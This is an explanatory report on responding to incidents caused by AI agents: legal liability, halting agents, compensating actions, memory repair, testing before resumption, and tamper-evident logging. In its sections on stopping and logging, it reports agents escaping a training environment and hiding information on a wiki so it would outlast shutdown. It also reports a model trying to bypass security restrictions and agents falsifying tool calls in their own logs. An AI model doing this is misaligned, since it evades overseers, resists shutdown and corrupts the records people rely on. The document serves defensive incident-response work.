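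The rule for blocking also works when the other company is unknown. Hugging Face, for example, shut out the intruders before it learned whose agents they were. Delegated tokens can help identify the owner, but only if the company that issued them recorded who was acting for whom.

A company might pause its agent needlessly because of a false report, or because a competitor wants to disrupt it. To limit this risk, the contract can require the reporting company to show what harm is occurring and to pay for pauses it requests in bad faith. If the agent runs something critical, the two companies can agree in advance on a safer alternative, such as requiring human approval for each action.

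### Which organisation answers for the harm?

An agent can't own property or pay damages, so courts look for a responsible person or organisation. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on the airline's website gave him wrong information about discounted fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The same reasoning would apply to an agent, although the chatbot was much simpler.

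At least three parties may be involved. The developer makes the model, the operator (which AI laws often call the "deployer") runs the agent, and the user gives it a task. One company may have more than one of these roles. OpenAI, for example, was both developer and operator in July 2026.

In the laptop case, the buyer will probably have to pay the supplier. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, lets two companies' software form a contract even if nobody at either company reviewed the terms. The buyer might not have to pay if the supplier knew about the cap, or if their contract allows cancellation. Otherwise, the buyer can try to recover the loss from the AI model's developer.

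That claim would depend first on their contract. Developers commonly limit how much they will pay, promise little about the accuracy of a model's output and make the customer responsible for how it uses the model. These terms can settle which company bears a loss, but they don't normally bind outsiders. If the executor had instead deleted another firm's data, that firm could still sue the buyer, and perhaps the developer.

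An outsider usually has to show that a defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct, which resembles Zhang and colleagues' test for a decisive error. But courts can also consider mistakes made after the earliest one. If two companies' carelessness combined to cause the harm, courts in many legal systems can hold both liable and divide the cost between them. Some let the victim collect the full amount from either company and leave that company to recover the other's share.

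Product liability is different because the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that a product was defective and caused the damage. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software, including AI. Courts may presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers injuries, damage to private property and the loss of personal files, but only for individuals, so a company that has bought overpriced laptops couldn't claim under it.

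The EU's AI Act mainly assigns duties to prevent incidents. For uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, the developer has to design the system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer has to follow the instructions and appoint competent people to oversee it. Pustozerova and colleagues note that amendments have postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

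These rules leave a difficulty that the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in 1980. He was writing about public officials, whose decisions often pass through so many people that no one person seems to deserve the blame. With agents, the developer's training, the deployer's instructions and the user's request may each be reasonable, but together they can still cause harm that none of the three parties foresaw.

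Some people argue that there is a gap in responsibility, because it is unfair to blame anybody for behaviour that a system learned from data and that nobody could predict. This is a reasonable argument about moral blame, but a weaker one about who should pay. An employer often has to pay for harm its employees cause at work, even if it did nothing wrong, because it chose to run the business and profits from it.

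California has barred one version of the gap argument. Since January 2026, a defendant there who developed, modified or used an AI system can't claim as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault.

People disagree more about whether the developer or the deployer should pay. The argument for making the deployer pay is that it chose the task, the tools and the spending limits, and it can buy insurance for the risks of its own business. A developer can't know that one of its customers has an executor that never checks its budget. Making developers pay for every such mistake might also lead them to forbid useful but risky work.

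The argument for holding the developer responsible is that only the developer can change the model. A flaw in a popular model can affect thousands of deployers, few of whom can inspect the model or would sue over a small loss. If deployers bear all the losses, the developer has less reason to fix the flaw. This argument is strongest when an agent ignores clear instructions from the deployer and weakest when the deployer never gave any.

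A sensible compromise is for the deployer to compensate the victim, then recover the money from the developer if the model was at fault. The victim is more likely to know whose agent it dealt with than which model the agent ran on. The victim also shouldn't have to prove which component failed, since even the best judge in Luo and colleagues' tests found the exact step in less than a quarter of long runs. The compromise works badly if the deployer is a small firm that can't pay, though compulsory insurance could help. It also works badly if the deployer's contract prevents it from recovering anything from the developer, which could be addressed in part by limiting the liability developers may exclude.

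Companies can settle responsibility by contract without waiting for lawmakers. A contract for an agent can state who pays if the model ignores a written limit, who pays if there was no written limit, and what happens if nobody can establish the cause. Splitting the cost equally is a workable default for unexplained failures, as long as any company that fails to hand over its agent's records loses the right to an equal split.

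## How is an agent stopped, its damage repaired and its work resumed?

An agent's owner may have the right to pause it, but still has to decide how much to stop. Stopping too little lets the harm continue, but a stop that is too broad can interrupt a transaction halfway or destroy the record of what the agent did. Responders then have to repair the damage and remove the cause before the agent can work again, and this usually takes much longer than stopping it.

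### How much to stop

Practice 6 of the October guidance, as Hale lists it, is to "mitigate and shut down undesired activity", which could mean anything from blocking one tool to cutting off a whole network. Suppose the payment agent is sending payments without approval. It receives invoices from an orchestrator and starts sub-agents to look up each supplier. The table lists the options for stopping it, from narrowest to broadest.

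| Option | What carries on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Block the payment tool | The agent still reads invoices and drafts payments | The agent may look for another way to pay |
| Require approval for every action | All the agent's work, at the speed of a person | Staff have to read each request, and may soon approve without reading |
| Pause the agent | Its sub-agents, unless someone pauses them too | Transactions stay half finished, and other agents wait for results |
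| End the agent and its sub-agents | Other agents and the servers | Anything the agent held only in working memory is gone, including evidence |
| Isolate the environment | Only what is already running inside it | Unrelated programs on the same servers lose their connections, and responders may lose theirs |

If responders know which tool is causing the harm, they can block only that tool. Otherwise, they should start with a broader stop and narrow it as they learn more. They should also set a time to review any broad stop, to avoid the excessive shutdowns that Japan AISI warns about.

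Pausing an agent is usually a better first step than shutting it down, because investigators can still copy its state. But a pause can leave a task half finished, for example when the agent has moved money out of a reserve account but hasn't yet paid the supplier. The software around the agent can prevent some of these cases by letting the current tool call finish and refusing the next one, unless the current call is the harmful one.

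The stop should also come from outside the model, because the model may misread or ignore a message telling it to stop. Responders should pause the orchestrator before the agents it manages, since many orchestrators replace an agent that stops responding.

### How fast can a stop take effect?

Four agents that each perform 30 actions a minute will together perform 1,200 in ten minutes. If a halt then needs 35 seconds to take effect, they will perform another 70.

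OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November 2026, that tracks jobs running models on the company's research computers and can stop them. When a monitor finds a problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. The halt can be delayed by up to 35 seconds. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes the delay to a temporary store of recent permissions, which may be slightly out of date. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

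The check takes place where the model runs, so it works even if the researcher who wrote the job forgot to include a way to stop it. Control Room also "fails closed", meaning the software refuses all requests if Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it. The drawback is that a fault in Control Room can halt harmless research. A hospital or a bank might not accept that for an agent its patients or customers depend on, and would need a safer manual procedure to fall back on.

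Control Room cuts off the model, but a program that the agent has already started on a server may keep running. Responders may therefore have to isolate the server as well.

Stopping an agent can take much longer without a working switch, as an incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026 shows. An agent in a training environment that was supposed to be offline got limited internet access and sent a question to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

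Agents working at the pace of the four above would have taken about 20,000 actions during that delay. A halt that began when the person acknowledged the alert and took 35 seconds would have cut the total to about 2,200, nearly all of them taken before or during the alert. A faster halt would hardly change that number, so an operator in this position would gain more from quicker detection.

The more agents are running, the more actions they can take before a halt takes effect. OpenAI has had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). At 30 actions a minute each, that many agents would take 175,000 actions in 35 seconds. No halt is fast enough to protect something that a single action can destroy, so the software has to check such actions before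 they happen.

Much of the delay in stopping an agent comes from people seeking permission. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that in December 2026 CISA urged organisations to contain intrusions by AI agents faster and recommended authorisation in advance. CISA was addressing attacks, but an operator can do the same for its own agents by deciding beforehand which stops the person on duty may order alone. Pausing one agent for an hour should be on that list, because a mistaken pause usually does little harm.

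### What continues after the agent has stopped?

Stopping the model doesn't cancel work it has handed to other systems. For example, a bank may be holding a batch of the agent's payments for release at five o'clock, and a script the agent scheduled may keep running every night. The agent may have left notes in shared memory, where another agent will read them and continue the work.

Agents sometimes deliberately store information where it will survive their shutdown. In June 2026 OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that they posted information there in case individual agents were shut down. When the wiki's administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer. Shutting down all of these agents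 would not have removed the page, and later agents could still have used it.

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) lists the places where the effects of an attack on an agent can persist, and responders can use the list equally well when there is no attacker. It includes the agent's memory, the index it searches for documents, its working files, its access tokens, other agents it communicates with and the channels through which its software receives updates. Responders should also check queues and schedules. They can find most of the affected items by searching each system for anything the agent's accounts have created or changed since the incident began.

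Responders should cancel queued actions, such as a payment due at five o'clock, before anything else because, unlike notes in memory, these actions have a deadline. Once the search is complete, they should watch for new activity for at least as long as the longest schedule they found, since a week of monitoring could miss a script that runs once a month.

### Undoing what the agent did

Some effects are reversible, so responders can restore the exact earlier state, for example by recovering a file from a backup. Others are compensable, which means that the original action can't be undone but a second action can make up for most of it, such as a refund for a mistaken charge. When an effect is irreversible, such as the exposure of a secret that strangers have already read or the loss of a file that had no backup, responders can only limit further harm, for instance by warning the people affected.

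An action can move from one group to another over time. A payment waiting in a queue is reversible. Once it has left the bank, it is compensable if the supplier agrees to return the money, and after the supplier has gone bankrupt it may be irreversible. An operator can therefore hold an agent's payments for 15 minutes before releasing them. In the case of the four fast agents, this delay could let responders cancel 1,800 actions instead of repairing them.

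Database researchers worked out how to organise compensation long before AI agents existed. A database normally treats a transaction as a unit, so that either all of it happens or none of it does. To guarantee this it may lock the records involved, and a transaction that lasts for hours would block everybody else. In a 1987 paper called *Sagas*, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into short ones, T₁ to Tₙ, and writing a compensating transaction C for each one that might need undoing. The system then guarantees one of two outcomes:

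T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ (everything completes)

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁ (the work stops after step j, and the system compensates for each completed step in reverse order)

Suppose the executor agent that overspent on laptops had completed four steps before the manager noticed.

| Step | Compensation | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| T₁: reserve $18,000 of the budget | C₁: release it | Nothing |
| T₂: order the laptops | C₂: cancel the order | A cancellation fee |
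| T₃: book a technician to install them | C₃: cancel the booking | A lost appointment |
| T₄: email staff a delivery date | C₄: email a correction | Staff have read both emails |

The system sends the correction first and releases the budget last. Otherwise, another agent could spend the money while the supplier still had a valid order. If the order has already shipped, it may be cheaper to continue with it and ask the manager to approve the extra cost. Garcia-Molina and Salem also allowed for this by letting a saga resume from a saved point.

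An agent may be stopped after it sends a payment request but before the bank replies, so its records don't show whether the payment went through. If a responder requests a refund for a payment that never happened, that creates a second error. The responder should check with the bank first, and give each compensating request, such as a refund, a reference number so that sending it twice has no further effect.

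Operators should write the compensations when they build the agent's tools, because working them out during an incident takes time. They will also learn which steps have no compensation. Those steps should run at the end of the task, after every check, or only after a person approves them.

### AIR, a system in which agents repair their own incidents

Responders may be too slow to repair damage that an agent causes within seconds. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) has the agent do the repair itself, following written rules. Each rule specifies the tool that triggers it, what counts as an incident (in ordinary language), and the steps for containment and recovery.

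In one example, an agent asked to report on a computer's configuration copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. After each step, AIR selects the rules for the tool the agent has just used, and the agent inspects its environment to judge whether each rule's condition is true. Here the agent finds the copied file, deletes it and checks that no others remain. AIR then ends the original task and has the agent write a new rule that blocks any future plan to copy files from system folders into user folders.

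Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on agents running on GPT-5, using tasks designed to cause harm. They counted only the tasks in which an incident occurred. The totals below add up their results for each type of risk.

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Prevented in later runs by a new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 567 | 542 (96%) | All 122 that were repairable | 535 (94%) |
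| Handles objects in a simulated home | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
| Uses a web browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

Xiao and colleagues treated the effects of 18 of the coding agent's 25 types of risk as irreversible. These types made up 445 of the 567 incidents (78%), so detecting an incident after the step that caused it was usually too late to undo the effects.

Written repair steps clearly helped. Agents that had to work out the repair themselves succeeded in about 81% of cases in the simulated home and 77% in the browser, and they took around 30% longer. This supports preparing repair steps in advance.

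The new rules also reduced incidents when Xiao and colleagues ran a sample of 100 coding tasks three times. The count fell from 54 to 6 and then to 0, with only nine new rules. In the simulated home, it fell from 67 to 5 and then to 2. Each round apparently used the same tasks, so these figures show that the rules prevent repeat incidents but are weaker evidence that the rules prevent unfamiliar ones.

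AIR is fast by human standards. On average it took 7 to 12 seconds to recognise an incident, 11 to 26 seconds to contain and repair it, and 36 to 94 seconds to write a new rule. In this design, the agent can't act while a check is running. The checks made harmless tasks take 40% to 44% longer. Xiao and colleagues suggest reducing this delay with a quick filter or a smaller model running alongside.

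AIR raised no false alarms in 50 harmless tasks in the simulated home or 35 in the browser. These samples are small, and the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35 tasks. The test counted harmless tasks that AIR mistook for incidents, so it doesn't show how often a new rule blocked a harmless plan. A company that lets rules accumulate should regularly check what they are blocking.

The people who wrote the rules for the main tests could see the list of risks. GPT-5 could also write usable rules, and agents using them detected between 85% and 96% of incidents. But some of its rules were too narrow, for example covering a metal fork in a microwave but not other metal objects, and some prescribed impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file that had no copy. Xiao and colleagues therefore want people to check the rules GPT-5 writes.

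AIR's main weakness in a serious incident is that it relies on the agent that caused the problem. An agent that has misunderstood its task may also misjudge whether it did harm, and an agent under an attacker's control has instructions that conflict with the rule. Xiao and colleagues suggest passing cases to a person when the agent reports low confidence, which won't help if the agent is confident but wrong. AIR seems best suited to small, frequent errors with a known repair. For payments and deletions, a separate program or person should carry out the compensation.

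### Repairing an agent's memory

Deleting a bad note may leave its effects behind. Suppose a manager tells the refund agent one busy afternoon that it can pay refunds under $50 without asking. The agent saves this as a note. That night a program condenses the day's notes into a list of working rules, including "small refunds don't need approval". A second agent copies the list. If responders delete only the original note, both agents will keep paying small refunds without approval.

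There was nothing wrong with the original instruction. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey drawing on 683 papers, emphasises that legitimate information can become unsafe when an agent reuses it for longer, or for more purposes, than its source intended. A scan for malicious text would not flag any of these notes.

Chen and colleagues also point out that an attacker needs only one route to succeed, whereas a repair must address every place where the information could influence the agent again. They found much research on keeping bad information out and blocking its immediate effects, but little on repairing the material derived from it or testing the agent after it starts learning again.

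With so little evidence, responders must choose among three imperfect methods. Wiping the memory removes everything the agent has learned, including customers' preferences and corrections to earlier mistakes. Restoring a copy from before the incident loses only what came later, but responders must know when the contamination began. Deleting individual entries preserves the most memory but carries the greatest risk of leaving a contaminated entry behind.

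In a careful repair, responders first stop all agents from writing to the memory. They then find the earliest bad entry and trace which other entries, summaries and rules came from it, including copies held by other agents. They move all of these to storage that investigators can read but agents cannot. The tracing is much easier if the software records the source of each entry when creating it.

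The repaired agent then needs two tests. In the first, responders give it a task that would have made it use the bad entry, such as a $40 refund. In the second, they let it store and condense new notes for several days in a test environment, then try the refund again. If the error returns, some source of it remains.

### Removing the cause when there is no attacker

When an agent causes an incident by itself, eradication means changing the agent or its surroundings. The examples below concern the forty payments sent without approval.

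| What to change | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Remove the right to send payments | The agent can no longer do that part of the job |
| Instructions | State that every payment needs a manager's approval | The model may overlook or ignore the sentence |
| Memory | Remove a note suggesting that approval is optional | A similar note may appear later |
| Tools | Make the payment tool refuse any request without an approval number | The agent may find another tool that lacks the check |
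| Model | Switch to another model, or have the developer retrain this one | New behaviour needs new tests, and retraining may take months |

Changing the tool is usually the best repair here, because the agent can keep working and the tool enforces the rule even if the model doesn't follow it. The instruction is still worth adding, because it reduces the time the agent wastes trying to get round the rule. Changing the instruction alone is quick, but it is unlikely to be enough if the agent has already ignored a clear rule.

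Sometimes the cause is how the developer trained the model. Axios reported that, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found evidence that its training may have unintentionally reinforced some of the behaviour involved. A company that rents the model can't correct the training, but it can report the problem to the developer, restrict the agent's permissions and tools, and consider whether a different model would be safer for the task.

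Before the agent resumes work, responders should be able to explain how the change they are making to it would have prevented the incident. If they can't establish the cause, they can still resume the work under tighter limits, provided they record the case as unexplained and don't treat the limits as temporary.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped and resumed its models' work several times in 2026, under increasingly demanding conditions. Benzinga's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards* reports that in July OpenAI halted staff access to a long-running model that had tried to get past security restrictions, then restored limited access with new safeguards. Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new monitoring caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones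 it missed to be low severity. The replay tested whether the monitor would catch misbehaviour, which is easier to achieve than stopping the model from misbehaving.

OpenAI took broader measures after the Hugging Face attack. It immediately paused its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then reviewed each type of work separately and moved safety research to the new environments first. When the paper was published on 18 August, a significant amount of work on Astra, OpenAI's next major model, was still on hold.

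OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and scoring, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to strengthen its test environments and extend its monitoring. The company estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

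These measures only partly worked in the September incident. The monitoring raised an alert within minutes, whereas in May and June agents had used the package store for weeks before responders understood what the agents were doing. But the September agent still got out of its environment, and the automatic stop failed.

OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days, until 1 October, to validate its repairs and complete further simulated attacks. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers, so that a single fault could no longer let an agent out. OpenAI did not resume the model involved and planned a fresh training run with more work on alignment. The incident involved only one question to a chatbot, but the same gap could have let a more harmful action through.

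In October OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company had used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. The models found ways to escape from isolated machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks meant to be separate. It is reassuring that OpenAI looked for these weaknesses, but the number it found is worrying. The tests also can't rule out that a future model would find more.

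In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument of the kind used for aircraft and nuclear power stations. OpenAI presents this as a goal it has not yet reached.

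OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out separate safeguards for research, use by staff and public release. According to 日本時事新聞, a model must pass a safety review before moving to each new stage, and OpenAI may halt training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. During research, frontier models train without internet access, and if a monitor detects a connection, it automatically calls the security team and stops the job. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation at this stage because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Staff use models outside that isolation, so stopping an agent then also involves dealing with the company messages and source code it can reach.

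### When can an agent resume?

Practice 7 of the October guidance asks organisations to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume. Strengthening is important because restoring an agent to its previous state, as a team can do with a server after a hardware failure, would return it to the state in which the incident happened.

A good first test is to replay the incident in a simulation with the repair in place. If the agent fails again, responders know that the repair is inadequate. If it succeeds, they still need to know how often it fails on other work. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, they need enough independent clean runs, n, that an agent failing at that rate would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

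(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000

The number of test runs needed to rule out a given failure rate is about 3 divided by that rate, so ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs. AIR raised no false alarms on 50 harmless household tasks, but by the same calculation its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 6%.

At ten minutes each, three thousand runs take 500 hours of agent time, but they finish in only five hours if 100 simulations run at once. If a run fails and responders change the agent, they have to start the count again, because the earlier runs tested a different agent.

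The result applies only to the conditions tested. Running an agent 100 times on each of 30 invoices shows how reliably it handles those invoices, but gives little evidence of how it will handle a new one. The runs also aren't independent if they share a memory, because one bad note can affect all of them. An update to the model or a tool requires new tests, and an agent that recognises a simulation may behave better in it than in real use.

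Even a proven failure rate may be too high. An agent that handles 1,000 invoices a day and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong makes about one mistake a day. That might be tolerable for a misspelt description but not for a payment to a stranger. For rare and serious failures, testing can't replace a control such as a payment tool that rejects unapproved requests.

The payment agent should therefore return in stages. For the first week it might only draft payments, while staff compare each draft with what they would have done. It could then send payments under $500 with approval, and later larger ones. Each stage needs a limit on the harm the agent can do, a minimum number of clean runs and a named person who decides whether to continue. It also needs a condition for going back a stage, such as a single attempt to pay without approval. Before the first stage, responders should confirm that the stop mechanism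 works, that they have dealt with every queued action, and that no old credentials remain valid.

### Practising the stop

A stop mechanism that nobody has tested may fail when it is needed, as OpenAI's did in September. Organisations can run drills for people and test the technical systems, since each reveals different faults.

In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an invented incident. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play in which participants have to make difficult decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. In an exercise about the payment agent, the organiser might announce that the agent has sent twelve unapproved payments, its owner is on a flight and salaries are due in an hour. The group would have to decide whether to pause the agent, and would find out whether anyone present has the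 authority to do so.

To test the stop switch in a live drill, the team runs a copy of the agent in a simulation with a harmless fault and doesn't tell the responders when the fault will appear. The team should measure the time from the first bad action to the alert, from the alert to the order to stop, and from the order to the agent's last action. Dehghantanha proposes "time-to-contain" as a general measure of security for agents, but measuring the three intervals separately shows which part of the response to improve.

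After the stop, the team counts the actions that still went through, looks for queued jobs and half-finished transactions, and tries the compensating actions. It should also switch off the halt system to check whether it fails closed, meaning that the agents stop when it is down. The team should repeat the drill after any major change to the agent, and run it at least once on a night or weekend.

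## What must be recorded, and who must be told?

A drill can also show whether the agent's logs are good enough to explain what it did. According to *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026), CISA built its logging advice for US agencies around a similar test of whether staff can use their logs during an attack. The agent's operator will also need the logs to answer outsiders, such as a victim that has to find out which of its files the agent read, or a regulator that may expect a report within days.

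### What to keep

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes of an incident involving an agent into three kinds: the system itself, such as its training data; the agent's context, such as a prompt injection; and the agent's "cognition", such as a misunderstood request. The paper recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools to help distinguish these causes.

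Their framework covers incidents without an attacker. For attacks, Pustozerova and colleagues add memory reads and writes, delegation, the boundaries between trusted and untrusted components, and communication between agents. They suggest that their description of the agent could also be used when the agent caused the incident. The longer list is therefore the better one to adopt, since responders often don't know at first which kind of incident they have. The table below combines both lists and applies them to the payment agent that sent forty payments without approval.

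| What to keep | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| Context: everything the model received, with the source and version of each document | Whether the approval rule was in front of the model, and whether an invoice contained hidden instructions |
| Tools: those available and those used, with each request and result | Whether the payment tool wrongly reported that a payment had approval |
| Memory: every read and every change | Whether an old note said that approval was optional, and where the note came from |
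| Identity: the account or token behind each call | Whether the agent paid under its own account or an employee's |
| Delegation: the chain back to the person or agent that started the task | Who asked for the payments |
| Messages between agents, and which agents took part | Whether the orchestrator left out the manager's condition |
| Effects on the server, such as new files and scheduled jobs | Whether anything is still running |
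| Autonomy: what the design allowed and what happened | Whether a person was really checking the payments |

The last row needs two entries because an agent's designed autonomy can differ from its autonomy in practice. For example, the design might require a manager to approve each payment, but if someone later set the approval screen to accept requests automatically after a minute, the agent was effectively working alone. Autonomy can also vary between tools and change during a task, so the log should include the approval setting that applied to each action.

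The same applies to tools. Pustozerova and colleagues compare agents to Android apps, which often request more permissions than they use. A list of the tools that the agent had but never used is worth keeping because it shows the operator which ones to remove.

The log should also record why the surrounding software allowed each action. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, argues that a separate policy program should decide whether to allow an action and record that decision, along with the policy version, the information it used and any human approval. A written policy of least privilege doesn't prove that the agent had only the privileges it needed at the time of the incident.

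Some logs are complete but nearly useless. An agent that works through a web browser may record its clicks as screen positions, which nobody can interpret once the page has changed. It is better to record "clicked Approve for payment 17", with a screenshot. Goli doesn't expect this level of detail for every agent, and an agent that only summarises public documents needs much less than one that moves money.

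Responders should also write down what people remember. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that there may be no single true account of an incident between a person and an agent. The manager may sincerely recall insisting on approval, while the agent's context contains only "please get these out today". The file should include both, and the manager's account will be more reliable on the first day than after a month of discussion.

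### Detecting changes to the log

An agent with enough access can alter its own log, and so can an employee who wants to hide a mistake. The main defence is to have separate software write the log somewhere the agent can't reach. A hash chain makes later changes detectable.

A hash function turns any text into a short string called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 256 bits. The same text always gives the same digest, a change of one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a digest. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's digest from the entry and the previous digest together:

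dᵢ = H(dᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, dᵢ is its digest, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of text. The digests below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Previous digest | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent asks the manager to approve payment 17 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2. Manager refuses | 7c1e | b04d |
| 3. Agent sends payment 17 | b04d | 52fa |

If somebody deletes entry 2 to hide the refusal, entry 3 still contains the digest b04d, which no longer matches any entry. If they instead change "refuses" to "approves", the digest of entry 2 changes and no longer matches the one recorded in entry 3.

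Somebody who controls the whole log can get round this by changing entry 2 and recalculating every digest after it, which takes a computer less than a second for a log of 10,000 entries. The operator should therefore regularly copy the latest digest to a system under separate control, perhaps at another company, so that a recalculated chain will not match the copy. Entries made since the last copy are still unprotected. If an agent makes an entry every five seconds, copying the digest hourly leaves up to 720 entries unprotected, while copying it every minute leaves up to 12.

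Even an intact hash chain proves only that nobody has changed the entries since the last copy. It doesn't prove that an entry was true when written, that its timestamp was right, or that the software recorded every action. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified tool calls in their own trajectories, and a hash chain would have preserved the false entries. To catch such entries, investigators have to compare the log with evidence the agent did not produce, such as the bank's record of payments.

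### Which event came first?

Agents that work together may run on different servers, and Pustozerova and colleagues list inconsistent clocks among the problems of reporting on such agents. A difference of a few seconds can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose the approval system's clock runs six seconds fast and the bank's clock is right. The system records an approval at 09:00:15 and the bank records the payment at 09:00:12, so the agent seems to have paid three seconds before it had permission. The approval actually came at 09:00:09, three seconds before the payment.

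Operators can reduce such errors by setting all clocks from a common source, using UTC and logging each clock's drift. When agents exchange messages, investigators can also establish the order of some events without relying on clocks. A message must be sent before it is received, as the computer scientist Leslie Lamport pointed out in 1978. If the planner's software adds the latest digest of the planner's log to each message, and the executor's software records that digest, the executor's log proves that everything in the planner's log up to that point existed before the message arrived.

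This doesn't help with events that have no message between them. If two agents deleted files from the same store without communicating, only the store's log can show which acted first.

### How long to keep it

The EU AI Act requires companies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that this may be too short for an attack that builds gradually, for example through notes planted in an agent's memory over several months. The Act also doesn't specify log fields for tool calls, memory changes or delegation, so logs kept for the full period could still lack what an investigator needs.

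Incidents without an attacker can also take a long time to surface. Anthropic disclosed in October that an agent had submitted a visa form in May. By October, a log kept for six months would have been close to expiring. Nobody has established how much activity before and after an incident an operator should keep on record.

Cost is a smaller obstacle than it appears. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps, its context averages 100,000 tokens and a token takes up about four bytes. If the software saves the whole context at every step, one run fills:

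200 × 100,000 × 4 bytes = 80 megabytes

A thousand such runs a day would fill about 14 terabytes in six months. But most of each context repeats the one before it. If each step adds only 1,000 tokens and the software saves only those tokens, the total falls to about 144 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap disk. The software must then save a full copy whenever it summarises or removes part of the context. Otherwise, investigators will rebuild a context that still contains the operator's rules, when the model may have been working without them.

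Keeping logs for a long time is harder to reconcile with privacy. A refund agent's full log contains customers' names, addresses and complaints, and may contain passwords. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. A customer may also have the right to have their data erased, but erasing a log entry breaks the hash chain.

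The usual solution is to store the sensitive text separately and put only its digest in the chain, so that the company can delete the text without breaking the chain. But a digest alone does little to protect short text such as a telephone number, because a computer can hash all ten billion ten-digit numbers and see which one matches. The software should therefore add a long random string to the text before hashing it, and delete that string along with the text.

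A company could keep full contexts for six months and the list of tool calls, identities and approvals, with customers' details removed, for two years. When responders open a case, they should suspend automatic deletion for every agent involved. The stored contexts also need their own strict access controls, since they may hold credentials that an intruder or a straying agent would look for.

### Can written reasoning serve as evidence?

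Pustozerova and colleagues want operators to keep everything a model writes while reasoning. This record can help investigators work out why an agent acted, which a list of tool calls seldom shows. But the record's value depends partly on how the developer trained the model.

Suppose a developer tries to stop a model from taking shortcuts by penalising it whenever its written reasoning mentions one. The model may learn to stop taking shortcuts, or it may only learn to stop mentioning them. Mentions would fall in either case, so the developer could think the model had improved when it had not.

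Written reasoning is therefore better evidence when it mentions a violation than when it doesn't. If the payment agent wrote "no approval yet, but I'll pay anyway", it was almost certainly aware of the rule. If it wrote nothing about approval, it may have overlooked the rule or left out its reasons.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much this could matter. Suppose an investigator begins by thinking it equally likely that the agent broke the rule knowingly or overlooked it, and that an agent which overlooked the rule never mentions it. If an agent that breaks a rule knowingly stays silent 10% of the time, then after reading silent reasoning the investigator should put the chance of a knowing violation at:

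0.1 / (0.1 + 1) ≈ 9%

If training has taught the agent to stay silent 40% of the time, the chance is 0.4 / 1.4, or about 29%, so the same silent trajectory is much weaker evidence of an innocent mistake here.

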